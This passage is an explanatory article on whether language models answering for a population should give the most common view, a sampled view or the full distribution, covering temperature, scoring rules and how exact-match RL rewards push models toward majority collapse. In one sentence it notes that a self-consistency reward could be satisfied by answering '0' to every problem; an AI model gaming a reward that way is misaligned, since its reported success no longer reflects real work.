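# How a Language Model Should Represent a Population's Opinions: The Most Common View, a Sampled View or the Full Distribution

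## Three ways to answer for a group

People use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer on behalf of groups such as American adults, Nigerians or Democrats. Members of a group disagree, so whoever builds or questions such a model has to decide what a good answer looks like. The problem arises in both AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act according to human intentions and values, and survey research, where social scientists have begun to test models as stand-ins for respondents.

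In December 2018, Pew Research Center asked a nationally representative panel of Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education to improve life for future generations. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reports the results from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew questions for testing language models: 53.8% chose "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". A model could answer this question for Americans in three ways.

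| Kind of answer | A possible reply | If someone asks again |
|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | "A top priority." | The same reply |
| Sampled answer | "An important, but not a top priority." | A fresh draw: 53.8% chance of "a top priority", 3.9% chance of "should not be done" |
| Reported distribution | "54% top priority, 34% important but not top, 8% lower priority, 4% should not be done." | The same shares |

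The modal answer is the one that more of the group gives than any other. On education spending a majority gives it, but that isn't always the case. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41 December 2018 Final Topline* (2019) includes another question from the same survey, on who will mostly pay for the long-term care of older Americans. On that question, 36% said older people themselves, 35% said family members and 28% said the government. Nearly two thirds of respondents did not choose the modal answer, and it leads by one point, well inside the margin of error.

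A sampled answer is one draw at random, with each answer's chance equal to its share of the group. Someone who asks once may get a view that 4% of people hold, with no sign that it is rare. It takes many draws to show how opinion is distributed. A reported distribution shows this in one reply, but it doesn't give a researcher a separate answer from each simulated respondent. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* that an ordinary random-number program could draw those answers from the stated shares, though the simulations they reviewed did not work that way.

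### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, as Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, explains. The probabilities come from raw scores called logits. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then its probability is

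p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. At T = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature sharpens them and a higher one flattens them. Two answers that stand at 70% and 30% at T = 1 move to about 84% and 16% at T = 0.5, and to 60% and 40% at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always takes the likeliest token. No temperature changes the order of the answers, so a model that ranks them wrongly will go on doing so.

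Three quantities are easy to confuse here. The first is the probability the model assigns to each answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by showing the model a multiple-choice question, taking the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and so on, and rescaling them to sum to 1. The second is how often the model gives each answer when a researcher asks the same question many times. The third is the share the model states in words for each answer when someone asks for a breakdown.

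For a one-token answer at T = 1, the internal probabilities and the long-run frequencies match. They can differ when the temperature changes or when the model writes out reasoning before it answers. The shares the model states can differ from both. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B and told it to produce one draw per call. It answered A in all 200 calls at T = 1. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it stated 70% and 30%.

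Raising the temperature does not close a gap of that kind. Jang and colleagues found that the top two logits were more than 14 units apart on some of their targets. Turning a 14-unit difference into a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the provider's maximum was 2.

Papers that report "the model's opinion distribution" measure different quantities. Santurkar and colleagues used internal probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used stated shares. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, collected one answer for each simulated respondent, mostly at T = 0, and pooled them. A model could do badly on one of these and well on another, so results from different papers can seem to conflict when they don't.

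Training affects all three. Pretraining teaches a model to predict large amounts of text and produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows. In Lambert's outline, instruction tuning teaches the model to respond in a question-and-answer format, and preference tuning then adjusts whole responses by contrasting better ones with worse ones. A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on answers that a program can mark right or wrong, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

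One common reinforcement learning method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model produces several answers to one prompt, a reward function scores each, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. For example, if a model gets a mathematics problem right in three of eight tries, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.375. Training then weights each right answer by +0.625 and each wrong one by −0.375. The original method also divides these weights by the spread of the rewards. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) explains that this method fits opinion data awkwardly because standard rewards score responses one at a time, whereas a distribution is a property of many responses together.

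Persona prompting needs no training. The user describes a person and asks the model to answer as that person. One of Ziaei's personas is a 68-year-old Roman Catholic man from Australia who has traditional views, trusts strangers and is moderately active in his community. Pooling the answers of many such personas is called silicon sampling. This relies on each call behaving like a draw from the opinions of people who fit the description, and the experiment with GPT-4o gives some reason to doubt that it does.

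### Who asks a model to speak for a group

Survey researchers are the most obvious users. Recruiting respondents is slow and expensive, and a model that reproduced a population's answers would let them pilot a questionnaire or test a policy message before recruiting anyone. They usually care about the spread of opinion as well as the most common view.

Developers also use models to replace human annotators, the people who label text as, for example, safe or harmful. Annotators disagree, and the standard way to combine their labels is a majority vote, which records only the most common answer. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups had identifiable rules picking out content that they judged unsafe but the majority labelled safe. Training a model only on the majority's labels leaves out those judgements.

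A newer approach uses digital delegates, models that each stand in for one person in a group decision. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained such models with the aim of reaching the same outcome as the people themselves would have reached through the same procedure. Only the delegates together represent the group, so if they all drift towards the same view, the group's disagreement is lost before any vote takes place.

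Something like this may already happen in practice. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public platform where AI agents deliberate for absent users. The researchers scored the similarity of opinions within each deliberation, with higher scores for more similar texts. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes about their users averaged 0.745, against 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, so the comparison is only suggestive.

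Some people just want to know what others think. Jo imagines a Californian voter who asks a model how the state is likely to vote on a ballot measure. "Yes" would be a poor answer if the split were 52 to 48.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the debate's vocabulary in *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. They define three ways a model can be pluralistic, but these do not match the three kinds of answer one to one.

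A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population if, for any given prompt, it is as likely to give each response as that population is. A model that samples its answers from the population's distribution meets this definition exactly. A model that reports the distribution conveys the same information but does not strictly meet the definition, because it gives the same reply every time, and hardly any member of the population would give that reply. To apply the definition, someone must also specify the population. A model that meets it gives common views their full weight even when they are harmful, an objection that Sorensen and colleagues raise themselves.

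Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. The reported distribution comes closest to this, but an Overton-style reply need not say how many people hold each view and may leave out views with too little support. The designer's threshold determines whether the reply includes the view of the 3.9% who oppose more education spending. Listing views without their level of support can make opinion look more evenly divided than it is. As one remedy, Sorensen and colleagues propose stating the support for each answer, which makes the reply more or less a reported distribution.

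A steerably pluralistic model can answer faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. The modal answer is enough when the perspective settles the question, as a particular ethical theory may settle a moral dilemma, but not when the perspective is itself a population. Democrats disagree with one another, so a model told to answer as a Democrat must still choose between giving the most common view, a sampled view or the full distribution.

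### The surveys and the measures

Most experiments in this field compare models with the same few surveys. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with results for the United States as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents GlobalOpinionQA, which combines 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey and breaks the answers down by country. The World Values Survey has run in waves since 1981 in over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Its seventh wave had 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*.

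Researchers can measure how far a model's answers are from those of the people in these surveys with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, Pew's rounded figures for education spending are 54%, 33%, 8% and 5%. A model that gives the most common answer on every call has shares of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. The differences are 46, 33, 8 and 5 percentage points, which sum to 92, so the distance is 0.46.

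Some of that distance can be due to chance when researchers estimate a model's distribution from a few draws. Meister and colleagues calculated that even 30 draws taken directly from the human distributions in their benchmark would differ from those distributions by 0.115 on average.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers. If every respondent chose "a great deal", a model that always answered "a fair amount" and one that always answered "not at all" would both be at distance 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the four education answers are numbered 1 to 4, turning the public's answers into those of a model that always gives the modal answer means moving 33% of people one step, 8% two steps and 5% three steps, so the distance is 0.33 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.64 steps. To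 get a similarity score, Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, here 3, and subtract the result from 1. This model scores 0.79 out of 1, even though it leaves out the views of 46% of the public.

Jensen–Shannon divergence also ignores order. It compares each distribution, p and q, with their average m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

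The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, and Durmus and colleagues report similarity as 1 minus that distance.

The dispersion ratio measures only spread. It is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, so 1 means the spreads match and 0 means the model gives only one answer. It directly tests for majority collapse, in which a model's answers concentrate on the most common view and minority views disappear. Ziaei included a baseline that always predicts each country's most common answer to each question. It matched 63.2% of individual respondents, more than any of the 16 models in the study, but its dispersion ratio was 0.

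However, a model can have a good ratio and still give wrong answers. A model that reversed the education figures, with 5% for "a top priority" and 54% for "should not be done", would have a ratio of exactly 1 and a total variation distance of 0.74. All of these measures require the group's distribution or a good estimate of it. Researchers who have only individual people's answers can use a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true distribution gives the best expected score.

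## What each answer is best for: the theory of scoring

Suppose that 60% of a group agree with a proposal, 30% neither agree nor disagree, and 10% disagree. A model answers for the group, and a scoring rule compares its answer with that of a member picked at random. The scoring rule determines which answer does best on average. Weather forecasters and statisticians worked out most of the theory long before language models existed, because they too had to judge each forecast against a single outcome.

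### Scoring a single answer

The simplest rule gives 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else. Let p(i) be the share of the group that gives answer i, and let the model give answer i with probability r(i). Its average score is

Σ r(i) p(i) ≤ max p × Σ r(i) = max p,

because no share exceeds the largest one and the probabilities r(i) sum to 1. So no strategy beats giving the modal answer every time. In the example, "agree" matches a random member 60% of the time. A sampled answer has r(i) = p(i), so it matches 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Sampling loses to the mode in every group, except where all the answers that anyone gives are equally common. This helps to explain why a baseline that always gave the most common answer matched more individuals than any of the models in Ziaei's study.

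Ordered answers allow partial credit. Number the answers 1 for "agree", 2 for "neither" and 3 for "disagree", and let the penalty be the distance between the model's number and the member's. The best answer is then the median. Moving the model's number up a little brings it closer to everyone above it and takes it further from everyone else, so the move helps only while more than half the group is above. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best answer is the mean. For any number x,

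E(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + Var(Y),

where Y is the random member's answer and μ is the group's mean, and only the first term depends on x.

In the example the median is 1 ("agree") and the mean is 1.5, a position that nobody in the group holds. When one answer has a majority, it is always both the mode and the median. If the group split 40/25/35, the mode would be "agree", the median "neither" and the mean 1.95. If it split 50/0/50, "neither" would minimise the expected squared error, even though nobody gave that answer.

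A well-informed forecaster can score poorly when the scoring rule doesn't match the question. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the statistician forecast the mean and absolute error favours the median. A forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician who stated the median scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the scoring function in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean.

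Someone who asks a model "What do Americans think about this?" hasn't specified which summary of opinion they want or how the answer will be scored. If a benchmark counts exact matches with individuals' answers, the mode (the most common view) scores best, whatever the person wanted to know.

No scoring rule makes a random draw the best single answer. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* explains that once the rule and the share of the group holding each opinion are fixed, each possible answer has a definite average score, so the forecaster can work out the best one and give it every time. Any argument for sampling must therefore be based on what many draws show together.

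### Scoring a reported distribution

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way of scoring forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to play the system by predicting something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a penalty for forecasts stated as probabilities. Applied to opinions, it is

Brier penalty = Σ (r(j) − o(j))²,

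where r(j) is the share that the report gives to answer j, and o(j) is 1 for the answer that the random member gave and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2. (For yes/no questions, many authors count only one of the two terms, which halves it.) For the report 60/30/10, the penalty is 0.26 if the member agrees, 0.86 if the member is neutral and 1.26 if the member disagrees. Weighted by how common those members are, the average is 0.54.

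To see that no other report does better, expand the square. If the member gives answer y, the penalty is Σ r(j)² − 2r(y) + 1. Averaging over members replaces r(y) with Σ p(j) r(j), and rearranging gives

average penalty = Σ (r(j) − p(j))² + 1 − Σ p(j)².

The first sum is zero when the report equals the true distribution and positive otherwise. The remaining 0.54 in the example comes from disagreement within the group, and no report can remove it. A report of 100/0/0, which puts all the weight on the most common answer, adds 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26, for a total of 0.80.

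A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives an expected score at least as good as any other report does, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses S(r, p) for the expected reward for reporting r when the truth is p. A proper rule satisfies S(p, p) ≥ S(r, p) for all r and p, and a strictly proper rule also requires that the two sides be equal only when r = p. For penalties the inequality is reversed. A proper rule doesn't correct a forecaster's mistaken beliefs, so one who wrongly expects 80/15/5 will also expect to do best by reporting 80/15/5.

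One rule that is proper but not strictly proper gives a point when the member's answer is the one with the largest stated share. If the true shares are 60/30/10, reports of 60/30/10, 100/0/0 and 40/35/25 all score 0.6 on average. No report scores higher than the true shares, but many false reports score the same, so accuracy computed this way can't detect majority collapse.

Brier saw that his own score does not have this problem. In his table of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who could not tell rainy days from dry ones would get the lowest average penalty, 0.42, by stating a 30% chance of rain every time. Always forecasting "no rain", the more common outcome, would give an average penalty of 0.60.

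### A zero for a minority view

The logarithmic score depends only on the share that the report gave to the member's actual answer:

logarithmic penalty = −ln r(y).

The average logarithmic score is −Σ p(j) ln r(j), which equals −Σ p(j) ln p(j) + Σ p(j) ln(p(j)/r(j)). The first term is the entropy of the group's opinions, which measures how divided they are and is 0.90 in the example. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the report is true and positive otherwise, so this score is strictly proper too.

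If the model instead reports 65/35/0, its average Brier penalty is 0.555, only slightly worse than the 0.54 for reporting the truth. Its average logarithmic penalty is infinite, because one member in ten disagrees and −ln 0 is infinite. A small non-zero share can also lead to a large penalty. Each time the model divides its stated share for "disagree" by ten, the penalty for meeting a member who disagrees rises by 2.3, without limit.

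The Brier score depends on differences between shares, which can't exceed 1. The logarithmic score depends on ratios, so cutting a share from 0.1% to 0.01% matters as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

If a model rounds its shares to whole percentages and gives 0% to a view that a few people hold, a single respondent with that view makes its average logarithmic penalty infinite over the entire benchmark. The Brier score, by contrast, barely penalizes leaving out small minorities. Dropping a view held by 1% of people and adding that share to another answer raises the average penalty by only 0.0002. *this-that-model-1.0* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) describes a small model trained with a mixture of the two scores to choose among stated options, and notes that the Brier part's penalty for rare confident errors is bounded.

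### Ordered answers

Like total variation distance, the Brier and logarithmic scores ignore the order of the answers. If a member disagrees strongly, a report that puts all its probability on "disagree somewhat" gets the same Brier penalty as one that puts it all on "agree strongly".

The ranked probability score fixes this by comparing running totals. With K ordered answers,

ranked probability penalty = Σ (R(k) − O(k))², for k = 1 to K − 1,

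where R(k) is the total share that the report gives to answers 1 to k, and O(k) is 1 if the member's answer is among them and 0 if it is not. Each term is a Brier penalty, in the one-term form, for a yes/no question: is this person's answer k or lower? The score is strictly proper because each of these terms has its lowest average when the running total is right, and the running totals determine all the shares. For a report that is certain of one answer, the penalty is simply the number of steps between that answer and the member's.

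In the example, the true running totals are 0.6 and 0.9, so the true report has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.33. The false report 60/10/30 moves 20 points from "neither" to "disagree", one step away. The false report 40/30/30 moves 20 points from "agree" to "disagree", two steps away. Both add 0.08 to the Brier penalty, but the ranked score adds 0.04 for 60/10/30 and 0.08 for 40/30/30.

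Researchers disagree about whether a score should take distance into account. Gneiting and Raftery describe the statistician José Bernardo's argument that a score should depend only on the probability given to what actually happened. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under some technical conditions, the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper scoring rule of this kind. Atmospheric scientists, however, favoured scores that give credit for near misses.

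For opinion scales, the near-miss view seems right to the extent that the steps between answers are meaningful. The ranked score treats every step as the same size and has no place for "don't know". It would make no sense for the question on who will pay for long-term care, because older people, their families and the government are in no particular order. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (Deka, 2026), a study of models that answer structured questions about medical texts, likewise describes a training reward that uses the ranked score only for questions with ordered levels.

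### Choosing between proper scores

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores, and one construction covers them all. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces it to McCarthy in 1956. Savage developed it in 1971 as part of a theory of personal probability, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous form. Let G(p) be the expected reward for truthfully reporting p. For a proper rule, G is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl or is flat in places. Going the other way, any convex G gives a proper rule through

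S(r, i) = G(r) + G′ᵢ(r) − Σ G′ⱼ(r) r(j),

where S(r, i) is the reward when the member gives answer i, and G′ᵢ is the slope of G in the direction of p(i). This is the height of the flat surface that touches the bowl at the report r. Because the bowl never goes below such a surface, a false report can't earn more than the truth.

The function G(p) = Σ p(j)² − 1 gives the Brier score with its sign reversed, and G(p) = Σ p(j) ln p(j) gives the logarithmic score. The rule that checks only the largest share has G(p) = max p. The graph of this function is made of flat pieces, so many false reports get the same expected score as the true distribution.

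Every strictly proper rule gives the truth the best expected score, but two such rules can rank false reports differently. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a report of 65/35/0 scores 0.555 and an even three-way split scores 0.667. The logarithmic score reverses that order, giving the even split 1.10 and the 65/35/0 report an infinite penalty. A benchmark's ranking of imperfect models can therefore depend on which proper score it uses.

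Under the scores in this section, a steady report also does better on average than one that varies around the right answer. Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026) prove this for the logarithmic score in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*: if the stated probabilities vary randomly, the expected score is lower than it would be for reporting their average. The same is true of the Brier score. A model that reports 80/15/5 half the time and 40/45/15 the other half is right on average, but its average penalty is 0.605, compared with 0.54 for reporting the average every time.

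### One sampled answer or many

A sampled answer is an extreme case of such variation. As a forecast, each draw assigns 100% to one view, so it reads 100/0/0, 0/100/0 or 0/0/100. These forecasts average to the true distribution, but a single one is wrong 54% of the time. Each wrong forecast has a Brier penalty of 2, so the expected penalty is 1.08, which is worse than the 0.80 for putting 100% on the most common view.

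Pooling helps. Suppose someone collects n independent draws and uses their frequencies as the report. The frequency of answer j varies around p(j) with variance p(j)(1 − p(j))/n, and these variances sum to (1 − Σ p(j)²)/n = 0.54/n. The expected penalty is therefore

0.54 + 0.54/n.

| Number of pooled draws | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.594 |
| 1,000 | 0.5405 |
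| Any number of modal answers | 0.80 |

Two draws still score slightly worse than the mode, but three or more score better. The number of draws needed depends on the group's split and on the choice of score. Two are enough for a nearly even split, such as 36/35/29, while a 95/4/1 split takes 23. Under the ranked score, the penalty is 0.33 + 0.33/n for n draws and 0.50 for the mode, so two draws are already slightly better.

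The modal answer is best for someone who will see only one answer and wants to guess what a particular member thinks. A single answer is a poor substitute for the shares if the person wants to know what the group thinks, and how poor depends on how they interpret it. The figures of 0.80 and 1.08 assume that the reader takes the answer to be everyone's view. A more careful reader might start by treating every possible three-way split as equally likely. On learning that "agree" is the most common answer, this reader would estimate a split of about 61/19/19, for a Brier penalty of 0.56. If the answer were instead described as one random draw, the reader would put 50% on the drawn answer and 25% on each of the others, for an average penalty of 0.65. Labeling the answer as modal or sampled would therefore avoid much of the error, though the modal answer is still more informative here.

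Someone who sees a thousand sampled answers can estimate the 60% share with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, while a thousand modal answers contain no more information than one. It takes 29 sampled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, the view that 10% hold.

The best distribution to draw from is also more lopsided than the true one when the frequencies of a few pooled draws are scored with the ordinary Brier formula. For the 60/30/10 group, it is 80/20/0 with two draws per question and about 69/29/2 with four. Ferro found the same effect for an event with a 25% chance, where the best probability to draw with was 0% for two draws, 17% for four and 21% for eight.

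Ferro describes a correction for yes/no outcomes that works with two or more draws, and Cheng and colleagues extend it to any number of options. The corrected score is twice the rate at which the draws match the person's answer, minus the rate at which pairs of draws match each other. Its average is 2Σ p(j) r(j) − Σ r(j)², which is highest when the model draws from the true distribution. In the example, sampling from the true distribution scores 0.92 − 0.46 = 0.46, and always giving the mode scores 1.20 − 1 = 0.20. With only one draw there are no pairs to compare, and Ferro shows that no useful correction is possible.

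### Distances that favour false reports

Jo names total variation and Wasserstein distance as quantities to minimise, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), a comparison of base and post-trained models, averages both over survey questions. Both studies compare the model with the whole distribution of human answers, so either distance is zero when the model is exactly right. A problem arises when a researcher has only one person's answer per question and measures the distance to that answer.

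The table gives the average penalty in the 60/30/10 group when each measure compares a report with one random member's answer.

| Measure | Report 60/30/10 (true) | Report 100/0/0 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.54 | 0.40 | 100/0/0 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 100/0/0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.37 | 0.40 | About 76/23/1, at 0.35 |
| Brier | 0.54 | 0.80 | 60/30/10 |
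| Logarithmic | 0.90 | Infinite | 60/30/10 |
| Ranked probability | 0.33 | 0.50 | 60/30/10 |

The total variation distance between a report and one person's answer y is 1 − r(y), so the average is 1 − Σ p(j) r(j). This is right-or-wrong scoring again, and the best report puts all its probability on the mode. Mitchell and Ferro work through the two-outcome case in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*. If a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is q, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated chance and the outcome, the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating 0% when q is below one half and 100% when it is above.

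Wasserstein-1 distance favours the median. To turn a report into one person's answer y, each share r(j) has to move |j − y| steps, so the average penalty is lowest when the report puts everything on the median, the answer closest to people's answers on average. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that, for a sample of any size, there are divided populations for which a report with no spread does best. The paper also reports that, when training models to predict a song's release year from its audio features, minimising the Wasserstein distance to individual outcomes gave clearly worse predictions than minimising the Cramér distance, which is the distance the ranked probability score uses. The Cramér-trained model also did better when scored by Wasserstein distance.

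Jensen–Shannon divergence is less extreme. It ranks the true distribution above putting all the probability on the most common view, but it ranks some distributions that exaggerate the majority above the true one. The top-ranked of these gives almost no probability to the view of the 10% who disagree.

More respondents reduce these errors. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) shows that the true distribution gets the best expected Wasserstein distance as the number of observations becomes large. But in its simulations of values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecast made of a few fixed points could still score better than the true distribution with as many as 25 observations. The bias is negligible for a national survey question with thousands of respondents, but it may not be for a small demographic group. For example,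 if 10% of a group say yes to a yes/no question, a sample of six or fewer will more likely than not contain no one who says yes, so the report with the lowest expected total variation distance is "0% yes".

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that distances derived from proper scoring rules have no such threshold, so the true distribution has the best expected score for any number of respondents. A researcher with only a few answers per question can therefore apply the Brier, logarithmic or ranked probability score to each answer and average the results.

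## Why rewarding a match with one person favours the majority

A developer with survey records could use reinforcement learning to train a model by showing it a question, comparing its answer with one respondent's, and giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. This exact-match reward is a natural choice to borrow from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where it suits mathematics problems because each has one right answer. Survey respondents disagree, so the same reward trains the model to give the most common answer every time, even if its answers initially matched the respondents' distribution exactly.

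### The expected reward is linear

The expected reward is the average score under right-or-wrong scoring, with p(i) as the group's share for answer i and r(i) as the model's probability of giving it:

Σ r(i) p(i).

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) write down the same sum for models that answer test questions, and note that putting all the probability on the mode maximises it. This is because the sum is linear in the model's probabilities. In the 60/30/10 group, moving one percentage point of probability from "disagree" to "agree" raises the expected reward by 0.01 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.005. The gain is the same for every point moved, so the expected reward keeps rising until no probability is left to move.

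The same thing happens in preference training. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) imagine that 51% of human labellers prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model gives the first response a slightly higher reward, and a model trained only to maximise that reward gives the first response every time.

### A few steps of training

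Training reaches this point gradually. In the simplest method, the policy gradient, each update changes an answer's logit by

step size × r(i) × (p(i) − average reward).

Suppose the model starts at 60/30/10. The average reward is 0.46, so the reward is 0.14 above average for "agree", 0.16 below for "neither" and 0.36 below for "disagree". Multiplying these differences by the model's probabilities gives changes of +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036. With a step size of 5, large enough to make the movement visible, training goes as follows.

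| Updates | Agree | Neither | Disagree | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.460 |
| 1 | 74.1% | 19.1% | 6.8% | 0.509 |
| 2 | 82.8% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 0.539 |
| 3 | 87.7% | 8.9% | 3.5% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 96.2% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.586 |

Rewarding a match with one respondent pushes the model towards the majority view even when its answers already match the population's split of 60% agree, 30% neutral and 10% disagree. A respondent who agrees raises the logit of "agree" by 0.24 (before the step size), one who is neutral lowers it by 0.18, and one who disagrees lowers it by 0.06. Weighted by how common these respondents are, the changes sum to +0.084. The 10% who disagree have little influence because they are few and because the model can only earn a reward for an answer it gives, and it gives "disagree" only one time in ten.

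In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) describe this as a feedback loop in which answers the model already gives often get larger updates. They argue that the objective itself causes the loop, whereas researchers have usually blamed too little exploration. It happens even when two answers are equally popular. If a group is split 40/40/20 and the model starts at 45/35/20, the model gets a push of 0.018 towards the first answer and 0.014 towards the second.

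The loop can also favour the wrong answer for a long time. If the model starts at 1% "agree", 59% "neither" and 40% "disagree", the first update raises the logit of "neither" about twelve times as much as that of "agree". With exact updates, "agree" would eventually win, because it is the only answer with an above-average reward once "neither" dominates. But a GRPO group of eight samples would include "agree" only 8% of the time at first, so a model trained this way could settle on "neither", a view that 30% of people hold.

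Gao and colleagues trained four small models, with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice knowledge questions. After GRPO, the models put at least 99% of their probability on the option they chose for 61% to 69% of the questions they got wrong. After training with a Brier reward, the figure was 0.3% to 1.2%. These questions have one right answer, so the two rewards have the same optimum in theory, and the difference comes from the effects of limited training on a small model. For opinion questions, the two rewards also have different optima.

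### Rewarding popularity instead of matches

Rewarding each answer by the share of people who give it still favours the majority, because the expected reward is Σ r(i)p(i), the same as when rewarding a match with one randomly chosen person. If 60% of people answer "agree", 30% "neither" and 10% "disagree", those answers get rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Minority views then get some reward every time, but averaging over respondents before training instead of during it only makes the updates less noisy, without changing their average direction.

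In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) discuss rewarding the model with the probability it gives to the recorded answer, instead of sampling an answer and checking it. On average, this reward equals the exact-match reward, so it also leads the model towards the most common answer.

With GRPO, rewarding an answer's popularity can be worse than rewarding a match with one person, because the original method divides by the spread of the rewards. If each group of samples is compared with one respondent, and the group is large, the average update increases Σ p(i) × 2 arcsin √r(i) rather than Σ p(i) r(i), where p(i) is the share of people who give answer i and r(i) is the model's probability of giving it. Always giving the most common answer is still optimal when a majority holds it. But if the population is split 36/35/29, an even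 three-way split scores 1.23 on this measure and always giving the most common answer scores only 1.13, so full collapse is no longer the best outcome. When the reward is the popularity itself, the division only rescales the update, and the model again collapses to the answer that 36% of people give.

Some related rewards use no human data. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Zuo and colleagues' TTRL, which samples several answers to a question and rewards those that agree with the majority. This makes some sense for mathematics, because a model's most common answer is often correct, but the paper points out that a model could earn the full reward by answering "0" to every problem. For opinions, the method rewards the model's own most common answer, which need not be the group's. A model at 40/45/15 would move towards 100% "neither".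 *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for rewards based on a fixed model's confidence in each token. That objective is also linear, so the best policy always chooses the token to which the fixed model gives the highest probability. In the paper's experiments on open-ended writing, such rewards improved many benchmark scores but made the text more uniform.

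### What happens to personas

Persona prompting may avoid this problem, because the most common answer can differ between personas. Whether it does depends on which people the reward compares each persona with and on how the groups are split. Suppose the two halves of a country are asked a yes-or-no question.

| Yes/no split in each half | True total | Reward: match with people in the same half | Reward: national popularity |
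|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 and 30/70 | 55/45 | 50/50 | 100/0 |
| 80/20 and 60/40 | 70/30 | 100/0 | 100/0 |

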